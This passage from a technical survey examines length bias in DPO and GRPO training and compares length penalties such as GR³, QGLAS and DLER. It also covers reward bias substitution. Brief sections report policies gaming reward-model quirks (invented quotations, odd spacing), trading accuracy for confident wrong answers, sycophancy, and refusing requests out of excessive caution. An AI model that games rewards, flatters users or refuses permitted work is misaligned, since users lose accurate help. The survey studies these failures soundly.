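| R-DPO | 311 | 317 |

SamPO didn't shorten answers on either model, although Lu and colleagues had found reductions of 9% and 11% on two others. R-DPO removed most of the growth, but Ferrara and colleagues argue that it overcorrected. They compared how well each policy's implicit reward predicted new human choices when the two answers differed in length and when they didn't. DPO predicted choices better when lengths differed, by 13 and 9 percentage points. R-DPO predicted them 4 points worse when lengths differed, which they read as a preference for the shorter answer. A policy that ignored length could produce the same result, because it would miss the choices people made because of length. Their results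 at a higher penalty of 0.02 are clearer evidence of overcorrection, since R-DPO's answers shrank to 138 tokens.

Preference labels don't show how much of a long answer's advantage was deserved. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for a bias that all annotators share, so the developer has to choose how much length to remove. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference policy's rate of long answers.

Recent results for length normalisation are mixed. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work by Ahrabian and colleagues to say that length-normalised DPO gives more concise answers and more stable training. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding normalisation to a variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks. The researchers note that normalising acts like a smaller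 β. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the normalisation and added a separate regularising term, which raised length-controlled win rates by 0.7 to 1.9 points on three models. A change other than normalisation can therefore produce a gain almost as large as Zhao and colleagues measured for normalisation.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β also multiplies the size of each training step, which further complicates comparisons across values of β. With a simple optimiser and a fixed learning rate, a policy moved further from the reference policy at a β of 0.002 than at 0.0005 or 0.01. More sophisticated optimisers partly hide the effect. When a study changes the length term and β together, some of the difference in answer length may come from how far training moved the policy.

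Open recipes have nevertheless adopted length-normalised DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) followed Tülu 3 and used this loss to compare preference datasets on eight models, with a β of 5 for seven of them. The study describes DPO as inherently length-normalised, but only this variant is. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a report on a small model, uses the same loss and β, and states that dividing by length removes the bias. Dividing by length does remove the token count from the implicit reward, but the policy can still learn to write longer answers if they win most of the training pairs.

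## How do length penalties work in reinforcement learning?

Dividing by length removes one cause of long answers in DPO, but it can create another in reinforcement learning. GRPO's loss divides by answer length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Answers can therefore grow either because longer ones earn higher rewards or because the update rule treats long and short answers differently even when their rewards are equal.

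Many of the models in this section write hidden reasoning before a visible answer. Extra reasoning can make the answer more accurate without giving the user more to read, so shortening the reasoning carries different risks from shortening the answer.

### Growth from the update rule

In GRPO, an answer's advantage, *A*, is its reward standardised within the group. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Leaving out clipping, the update for a group of *G* answers is

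$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the length of answer *i* in tokens and *y<sub>i,t</sub>* is its token number *t*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced a length bias to the factor 1/*n<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens while the other has 2,000. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.002, and each token in the long one gets −0.0005. Training discourages the short wrong answer four times as strongly, so the policy's mistakes tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same factor favours the short ones.

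Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with each method, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outputs grew under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Its wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter than GRPO's. Some of the growth that many people had taken as a sign of a model learning to reason may have come from the loss. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same diagnosis, and found that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and wrong answers.

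Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by standard deviation, so the comparison can't show how much the length term contributed. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always gets wrong, and removing that division could also shorten wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias has little effect in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers roughly balance in each update and push length in opposite directions. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole answer, where correct answers dominate the updates and outputs tend to shrink.

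PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked do. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

The two causes of growth are hard to separate in practice. When NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with RLHF, outputs quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning. The reward model received only the final answer, so it could not have rewarded long reasoning directly. According to NVIDIA, the policy reasoned more to earn better rewards, although chat prompts usually don't need much reasoning. NVIDIA used GRPO, so the update rule may also have contributed.

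### Subtracting points for length

A length penalty changes the reward. The simplest kind is additive and subtracts a fixed amount λ for each of an output's ℓ tokens:

$$R' = R - \lambda\,\ell$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.02 points per 1,000 tokens. On a hard problem, the policy succeeds 10% of the time after 8,000 tokens of reasoning, for an expected reward of 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. A 50-token guess that is always wrong gets −0.001, so the policy gets a higher expected reward by guessing than by trying to solve the problem.

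GRPO makes this problem worse because it amplifies a small length penalty just as it amplifies a small length bonus. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by the penalty, so even a tiny penalty can train the policy to stop attempting problems it can't yet solve.

In the study of length inflation introduced in the fourth section, Li and colleagues tried additive penalties of several strengths. Each one quickly shortened outputs and lowered the task reward. They also tried the penalty from Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from Moonshot AI, and training collapsed. That penalty gives short wrong answers no bonus but deducts points from long ones, so a wrong answer still scores better if it is short. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) also warns of "short but wrong" outputs. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) avoided collapse by relaxing the penalty when outputs became too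 short, and cut tokens by more than 50% with comparable accuracy.

An additive penalty is safer when another part of the reward opposes it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, a deduction for long reasoning led to a stable length because the rubric reward favoured longer reasoning. NVIDIA also used additive terms in Nemotron 3 Nano's chat training, one for reasoning and one for the visible answer. For each prompt, the output with the shortest reasoning gets 0.5 points more than the one with the longest, and the same applies to the visible answers. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each earn another 0.5 points only if the output's quality score is in roughly the top fifth of its group.

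Quality scores run from about 1 to 5. With the length penalty, an output that scores 3.0 can beat one that scores 3.9 if the first has the shortest reasoning and visible answer and the second has the longest of both, but a useless reply that scores 1 can't, however short it is. NVIDIA reports a 30% fall in verbosity without a loss of accuracy. It doesn't say how much of the reduction came from reasoning and how much from visible answers, so users may have received shorter answers or only waited less time for them.

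### Penalising only correct answers

Another way to stop a policy from giving up is to penalise length only when the answer is correct. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out a version by Arora and Zanette:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to the same prompt. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, and one that is two standard deviations longer gets 0.82. A wrong answer gets 0, however short it is.

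Some methods also apply the length penalty only once the policy is accurate enough. *When to Continue Thinking* applies it only when accuracy within a group passes a threshold, then strengthens it as accuracy rises. Short-RL, described in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), penalises only correct answers or turns the penalty off when accuracy drops across a batch.

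Even when wrong answers are exempt, a length penalty can lower accuracy on easier problems. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's penalty at two strengths. On MATH500, which contains mostly manageable problems, the two versions scored 76.0 and 60.5, compared with 87.2 for plain GRPO. Scores on the much harder AIME 2024 competition did not fall. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty's division by the standard deviation of correct answers' lengths. Correct answers to an easy problem all have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens can lower the reward as much as thousands would on a hard problem. In one example, the policy tried to rotate a complex number in a single line of reasoning and got it wrong.

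*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that mixing length penalties with correctness rewards often hurts performance. One reason is that GRPO compares each answer with the group average. If every answer in a group is correct, any length penalty, however small, gives the longer-than-average answers negative advantages, so the policy learns to avoid some correct answers.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

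A penalty that applies only to correct answers needs a clear line between right and wrong, which a reward model's graded scores don't provide. Li and colleagues tried several cut-off scores in chat training, and every one gave lower rewards than plain GRPO and overly short answers. Their own method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the group's average length, ℓ̄:

$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

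With α = 1, the factor works as follows:

| Answer | Original reward | Length | Factor | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | Group average | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 1 | Twice the average | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0 | Any | Any | 0 |

A wrong answer can't gain by being short, because zero times any factor is zero. With graded rewards, length matters more as quality rises.

The factor can still outweigh quality if α is too large. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 and is twice the average length, while another scores 0.5 and is half the average. With α = 1, their penalized rewards are 0.30 and 0.33, so the worse answer scores higher. With α = 0.33, they are 0.54 and 0.43. In the experiments, α = 1 made outputs much shorter but gave smaller accuracy gains. Li and colleagues therefore choose the largest α at which an answer with the top reward and average length almost never falls below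 the group's average reward. They used 0.33 for mathematics and code, and only 0.00133 for chat.

The chat models wrote no hidden reasoning, so the user could see all the tokens counted in this table. The table gives scores, with average token counts in brackets.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
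| GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

GR³ matched or beat plain GRPO with about half the tokens. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and plain GRPO lowered the smaller model's score. The Arena-Hard scores have no length control, so a judge that favours long answers would have favoured plain GRPO.

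At α = 0.00133, an answer twice the average length gets only about 0.13% less reward than it would at average length. That can still affect training, because GRPO magnifies small differences when the answers have similar scores.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering, so most of the tokens in this table are reasoning tokens. The last row shows an existing model trained with a fixed token limit.

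| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4 (13,213) | 39.4 (14,032) | 92.1 (3,994) |
| GRPO | 57.1 (11,079) | 44.7 (12,540) | 92.1 (5,006) |
| GR³ | 60.1 (7,923) | 46.9 (8,582) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| DLER | 49.5 (3,272) | 35.6 (3,288) | 93.2 (1,650) |

GR³'s lead over GRPO on AIME is small, since each year's competition has only 30 problems and three points is about one problem. The reduction in tokens is much larger. On one coding benchmark, GR³ scored slightly below GRPO (41.6 against 42.4) but used about a third fewer tokens. Much of GRPO's reasoning therefore seems unnecessary for these tasks.

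### Letting quality set the direction

GR³ adjusts rewards for length before GRPO compares them with the group average, so training can discourage a good answer because it is long. Suppose a reward model scores two answers 0.62 and 0.60, and the higher-scoring one is three times as long. With these scores, training would encourage the longer answer. With α = 0.3, GR³ changes the scores to 0.43 and 0.52, so training encourages the shorter answer instead.

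In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by applying GR³ at that strength to stored answers from three kinds of training. GR³ reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages under graded rewards, but only 0.30% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

Their method, QGLAS, computes the advantages from quality alone and adds length afterwards:

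1. Find the answers with positive advantages and average their lengths.
2. Give a bonus to those that are shorter than this average. The bonus grows with the saving in length, up to a cap.
3. Leave all other advantages unchanged.

The bonus is larger when the favoured answers are similar in quality and smaller when they differ. It can't reverse an advantage's sign because it only raises advantages that are already positive. In the two-answer example, only the better answer has a positive advantage, so the average length of the favoured answers is its own length, and it gets no bonus.

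Weng and colleagues trained two models on open-ended prompts and adjusted each method until outputs were about a third shorter than without length control. Scores are averages over instruction following, difficult chat prompts and creative writing. Token counts, in brackets, include reasoning and visible answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 (3,792) | 43.0 (6,571) |
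| Quality reward only | 32.0 (4,207) | 60.3 (7,199) |
| GR³ | 29.2 (2,824) | 55.1 (4,780) |
| NVIDIA's method | 29.1 (2,877) | 54.8 (4,935) |
| QGLAS | 32.3 (2,845) | 60.0 (4,904) |

QGLAS kept nearly all of the gain from training on quality alone, while the other two methods kept 68% to 76%. To test whether sign reversals caused the loss, Weng and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with GR³ and set every reversed advantage to zero. GR³ then kept 86.8% of the gain, up from 75.5%, so reversals explain part of the gap. The adjustable bonus matters too, because QGLAS with a fixed bonus strength kept only 82.0%.

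The comparison is less fair to GR³ than it looks. Weng and colleagues set GR³'s α to 0.3, more than 200 times the value that Li and colleagues chose for chat. They also turned off the division by the standard deviation that would have amplified a smaller penalty. QGLAS clearly did better in this setup, but the result doesn't show that QGLAS would beat GR³ as Li and colleagues tuned it.

Instruction following also got worse, which the averages don't show. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 53.0 on the instruction-following benchmark before training, 40.1 after training on quality alone and 39.0 with QGLAS. Most of the drop therefore occurred without length control, and QGLAS preserved it along with the other effects of the quality reward.

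### Fixed budgets

A developer can also set a token limit and cut off any output that reaches it. An output that stops before giving its final answer usually receives no reward, so the policy has to learn to finish within the limit. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, argues that this crude penalty works well with better optimisation, including normalising rewards over the whole batch. It reports cutting output length by more than 70%, with higher accuracy than earlier methods.

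Li and colleagues' table shows less favourable results. DLER's 7-billion-parameter model scored below its starting model on both AIME competitions, though it used about a quarter of the tokens. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on all the mathematics tests. In a separate comparison at that size, a 4,000-token limit gave a score of 32.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0 for plain GRPO, but the two scores on MATH500 were almost the same. The limit mainly lowered scores on problems that needed long reasoning.

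*LACONIC* (2026) sets a budget for the average output length, so hard problems can use more tokens if easy ones use fewer. It adjusts the weight of the length penalty during training to keep the average on budget. With budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, average lengths quickly fell below the budget and stayed near it.

A limit can also apply after training. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), the system stops the output at the limit and adds a prompt that forces the model to give its final answer, even if its reasoning is incomplete. The study also used reinforcement learning to shorten outputs by a factor of about 2.4 on average, with small losses in accuracy.

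Low token limits during training make it harder to tell whether length penalties shorten reasoning. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that many methods train with a limit of around 4,000 tokens, although the original models trained with 16,000 to 24,000. The lower limit alone may shorten reasoning, so researchers need a comparison run with the same limit and no penalty to measure the penalty's effect.

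### What developers report using

Several developers penalise only outputs that come close to the maximum length. DAPO, an open training system from 2025, deducts nothing until an output nears the limit, then deducts more as the output gets longer. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) does the same but reduces the deduction for correct answers to hard problems. If the policy solves a problem in one attempt out of four, a long correct answer receives a quarter of the penalty and a long wrong one receives all of it. A wrong 50-token guess scores no better than a long wrong attempt that stops before the penalty begins, so the policy has much less incentive to give up early.

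Light-R1, another 2025 reasoning model, rewards short correct answers but caps that reward. According to the survey, the cap prevents a "length collapse" early in training. For reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a limit of 49,000 tokens and a filter that excludes longer outputs from training, so the policy receives no penalty when a hard problem needs a longer output.

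## How can one tell whether a length correction worked?

Developers usually check a length correction in two ways. They score a fixed set of test answers with the corrected reward model to see whether the scores still correlate with length, and they train a policy to see whether its answers get shorter. A correction can pass both checks and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues study one way this happens, which they call reward bias substitution. The developer removes the reward for length, and training then pushes the policy toward another feature that the reward model favours.

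### Why a fixed test set can mislead

The made-up scores for capital cities and vaccines in the third section show the simplest problem. Ten extra words lowered the score by 0.2 points within each prompt, yet the pooled correlation between length and score was +0.95. A straight line fitted to all six scores rises by about 0.19 points per ten words. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero, so the correction looks perfect. Within each prompt, however, ten extra words now lower the score by 0.39 points, nearly double the original penalty. This matters because a policy learns only from comparing answers to the same question.

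The second problem is that training produces answers the test set doesn't contain, and measuring within prompts doesn't solve it. In a policy's own answers, length is correlated with other features, such as hedging. Hedges like "I'm not sure, but" add words, so training a policy to be brief can also teach it to drop them. Most reward models already score an answer higher without the hedge, which adds to the pressure to drop it.

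Reward models have many other exploitable features. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models from the third section. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong AI judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations attributed to named officials.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

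Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any spurious feature other than length changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to quality when the other features are held fixed.

| Quality of answers | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
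|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If a policy pads its answer about bleach and vinegar, a successful correction removes the padding and keeps the warning against mixing them. An overcorrection also removes the advice to get into fresh air. In a harmful substitution, the policy drops the padding but starts to give wrong advice in a more confident tone.

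### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting. They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a quiz without answer options. On TriviaQA, the policies also stated how likely their answers were to be right.

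| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Under the strong penalty, the policy got far more quiz questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A developer who looked only at length and MMLU would miss these problems and conclude that the penalty had worked.

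The runs differed only in the penalty, and the policies trained without one stayed close to the starting model. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in accuracy. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 extends from 0.29 to 0.52.

The evidence that pressure shifted to confidence is weaker. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher stated confidence for only 0.04. A reward for sounding confident doesn't obviously explain the drop in quiz accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change, and they didn't count refusals, which would also lower accuracy.

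There was also very little growth in answer length to correct. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, and without a penalty the average grew by only 12. The milder penalty more than reversed that growth, and its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, although Lamparth and colleagues point out that four seeds may be too few to detect it. The clear harm came from a penalty that pushed answers 22 tokens below their starting length. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a moderate penalty affects a policy whose answers have doubled in length.

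#### Sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a rise in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because favouring short answers could also favour answers that endorse the user. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

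However, the penalised policies didn't abandon their answers significantly more often when a user pushed back. The link between length and sycophancy also depends on the measure. When the researchers asked the models separately for a yes-or-no verdict on each author, lenient verdicts weren't reliably associated with length. In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues reported that the link changed direction when human and AI judges disagreed. The revised paper drops that claim and notes that neither of its two labels comes from a human annotator.

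#### Has anyone repeated it?

No independent team appears to have replicated the GRPO experiment or published a reply to the paper. The closest earlier result that Lamparth and colleagues cite is by Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three models with PPO and a length penalty. An AI judge's preference for the policies still declined late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse requests out of excessive caution. Miao and colleagues showed these refusals only through examples and didn't compare them with those of an unpenalised policy.

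Length corrections can also have good side effects. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes GRPO runs that penalised length on mathematics problems. Policies whose reasoning shrank more also became more faithful, as measured on questions that came with a hint. The trained models were more likely to acknowledge afterwards that they had used the hint, though they took more shortcuts. Those runs shortened reasoning rather than chat answers, so they are not evidence for or against the drop in quiz accuracy.

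### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections from the sixth section: Huang and colleagues' local regression, which subtracts a fitted curve from the scores, and Fein and colleagues' null-space projection. They used a small Llama model to generate 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the answer each reward model scored highest before and after correction. They fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

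On everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, local regression cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Best-of-64 selection depends on the within-prompt correlation, so the drop in the pooled correlation alone does not show that the correction worked. In the next table, the win rate is how often a length-controlled judge preferred the corrected model's pick to the original model's.

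| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After local regression | After projection | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
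| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

Local regression helped DeBERTa but left all four newer models favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the original. Projection moved every correlation toward zero and, as Fein and colleagues had reported, improved the selected answers for four of the five models.

On school mathematics, local regression erred in the other direction. All five reward models ended up favouring longer solutions, and the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096. Hard problems tend to have longer solutions and lower scores, so a single curve fitted to all prompts probably slopes downward, and subtracting it gives long solutions extra points. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the accuracy of the selected solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

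The within-prompt correlation is the better diagnostic, but it doesn't reliably predict quality either. Projection brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation almost to zero but produced the worst win rate in the table. Local regression gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest bias in the table, yet the model's picks improved slightly.

Most of these differences are small, and the comparison isn't independent, since three of the paper's five authors also developed the projection. The re-test used local regression at its standard strength, as Huang and colleagues had, without tuning it for each reward model. In the original study, DPO policies trained with the corrected scores gained roughly 7 to 9.5 points of length-controlled win rate. The re-test shows that a correction can fail even when the pooled correlation is near zero, but it doesn't show that local regression usually fails in training. It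 also didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so we can't tell whether local regression failed through substitution or overcorrection.

### Can a better test set solve the problem?

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a benchmark cannot show by itself whether a length correction worked, even if it records everything about its test answers, including their features, their true quality, and their scores before and after the correction. For any KL penalty coefficient β, there are four reference policies for which every possible test-set score is identical, yet the same correction leads to four different outcomes: success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution, and overcorrection.

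The proof assumes that training reaches the best policy, as given by the formula in the first section. It also assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature is redundant, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The test answers must also differ in distribution from the reference policy's answers.

The proof needs only three features, which we can call length (*y*<sub>1</sub>), confidence (*y*<sub>2</sub>) and usefulness (*y*<sub>3</sub>). True quality is usefulness alone. The reward model scores all three equally, and the correction removes length:

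$$R = y_3, \qquad r = y_1 + y_2 + y_3, \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = y_2 + y_3$$

In the test set, length, confidence and usefulness are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. In the reference policy's answers, each feature has the same distribution, but length can be correlated with confidence (correlation *ρ*<sub>12</sub>) and usefulness (correlation *ρ*<sub>13</sub>).

Rewarding a feature also raises whatever tends to come with it. For bell curves, the best policy's average for each feature rises by 1/β times the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, counting a feature's correlation with itself as 1. Removing the reward for length therefore changes the averages by

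$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{usefulness}} = -\frac{\rho_{13}}{\beta}$$

With β = 1, the four reference policies give these results:

| *ρ*<sub>12</sub> | *ρ*<sub>13</sub> | Change in confidence | Change in usefulness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
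| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be more useful, so the reward for length was also making answers more useful. In the first row, longer answers tend to be less useful, and removing the reward for length helps. The test set contains neither correlation, so no score computed from it can distinguish the rows. (Bell curves have no bounds, so the proof cuts them off at a large finite value, which doesn't change the outcomes.)

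The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls. Setting *ρ*<sub>12</sub> to −0.5 would make confidence rise, as it did in the GRPO experiment, and the proof would still work. But the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even when the policy exploits that feature less, so a study that applied it literally could report substitution when a correction had reduced two biases.

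The theorem has an exception when the test answers come from the reference policy and the developer knows β. The developer can then estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each answer by exp(*r*/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

Test-set scores can still be useful, because the theorem proves that they can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of PPO. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose a reward model, but a good score doesn't prove that a particular correction was harmless.

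#### What would be enough?

A second theorem shows that a study can settle the question if it also has answers from the policies trained on the original and corrected rewards, a measure of the answers' true quality, and a list of the spurious features. The average changes in quality and in each listed feature then determine whether the correction worked.

This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those changes define the outcomes. The difficulty is in the assumptions, because nobody can measure the true quality of open-ended answers directly or has a complete list of spurious features. Measurements are also noisy, so researchers have to decide how large a change must be to count. Averages can hide changes too, for example if a policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

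The second theorem needs only the two policies, so it also covers DPO. The impossibility proof applies to DPO when a developer corrects the implicit reward directly. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same problem with methods that change the loss, such as R-DPO, but don't prove it.

### What have published studies measured?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting reward biases, many of them about length, and found none with enough evidence to certify a successful correction.

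- Five works include at least one setting in which answer quality appeared to fall.
- Twelve others report better policies but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

The missing evidence doesn't show that the corrections failed. The twelve works with better policies may have corrected length bias without side effects, and a developer who cares mainly about overall quality has reason to use their methods. But none of the 30 works measured a trained policy's confidence, so the side effect in the GRPO experiment would have gone unnoticed in all of them.

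The five apparent failures should also be interpreted cautiously. Two come from the best-of-64 re-test, and the other three rely on AI judges comparing shorter answers with longer ones. For example, Bu and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred the policy trained on length-balanced data 25% of the time and the ordinary policy 45% of the time. But the first policy's answers were less than half as long, so the judge may have been reacting to length.

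In the R-DPO study by Park and colleagues, both penalties lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45% at one value of β. They described the change as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Park and colleagues trained each setting only once and again used GPT-4 as the judge.

### What should a study report?

The recommendations by Lamparth and colleagues amount to the following list:

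- **Answers produced under optimisation.** Use the original and corrected reward models for best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from the same reference policy. Best-of-N is cheaper but only approximates training.
- **Quality, from an independent judge.** A judge that shares the training reward's criteria may share its mistakes. The rubric-trained medical policy in the fourth section won with the rubric in view and lost without it.
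- **Other features of those answers.** Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably hedging and formatting as well.
- **Within-prompt correlations.** A pooled correlation can reach zero while the bias that affects training grows.
- **The spread of scores before and after.** A correction that shrinks the spread acts like a larger β, which can shorten answers even if the length bias remains.
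- **At least two reference policies from different model families.** The impossibility proof gets four outcomes from one reward model by changing only the reference policy.
- **More than one source of labels.** Corrections fitted to human and AI preferences may remove different things.
- **Weaker versions of the correction, if quality falls.** If a half-strength correction beats no correction, the full version was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

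Even a study that reports all of this can rule out substitution only for the features it measured. A study that tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed the excessive refusals that Miao and colleagues found.

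## What do longer answers cost to produce, wait for and check?

Two hundred tokens are about 150 English words, or one long paragraph. Training can add far more to an answer, as plain GRPO did in Li and colleagues' chat experiments. Two hundred unneeded tokens per answer is therefore a modest amount of output inflation, and a convenient unit for estimating the added expense, waiting and checking.

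### Why output costs more than input

A language model has to generate each token of an answer before it can compute the next, so it runs the whole network once per output token. The tokens in a prompt are all available from the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel. This difference is a large part of why providers charge more for output than for input.

For a prompt of *p* tokens and an answer of *n* tokens, the number of arithmetic operations needed to write the answer is roughly

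$$C \approx 2Pn + k\left(pn + \frac{n^2}{2}\right)$$

*P* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. The second term covers attention, in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and *k* depends on the model's design. In a chat answer of a few hundred tokens, the first term dominates, so doubling the answer's length roughly doubles the computation. In reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, the squared term also starts to matter.

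Longer answers also take up more memory. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps a key-value cache, which stores two sets of numbers for every token in every layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token in each layer, at two bytes each. That is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 66 megabytes for an extra paragraph of 200 tokens. This is a tiny share of a server's memory, but the server holds many users' caches at once and can't free a cache until that user's answer ends.

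When a server generates answers for several users in a batch, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory at each step, but one fetch can serve the whole batch. The fetch usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Long answers stay in the batch longer and leave room for fewer users, so the server completes fewer answers per hour. Speculative decoding reduces the delay by having a small model guess several tokens that the large model then checks in a single pass, but a longer answer still needs more passes.

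### Two hundred tokens, a million times

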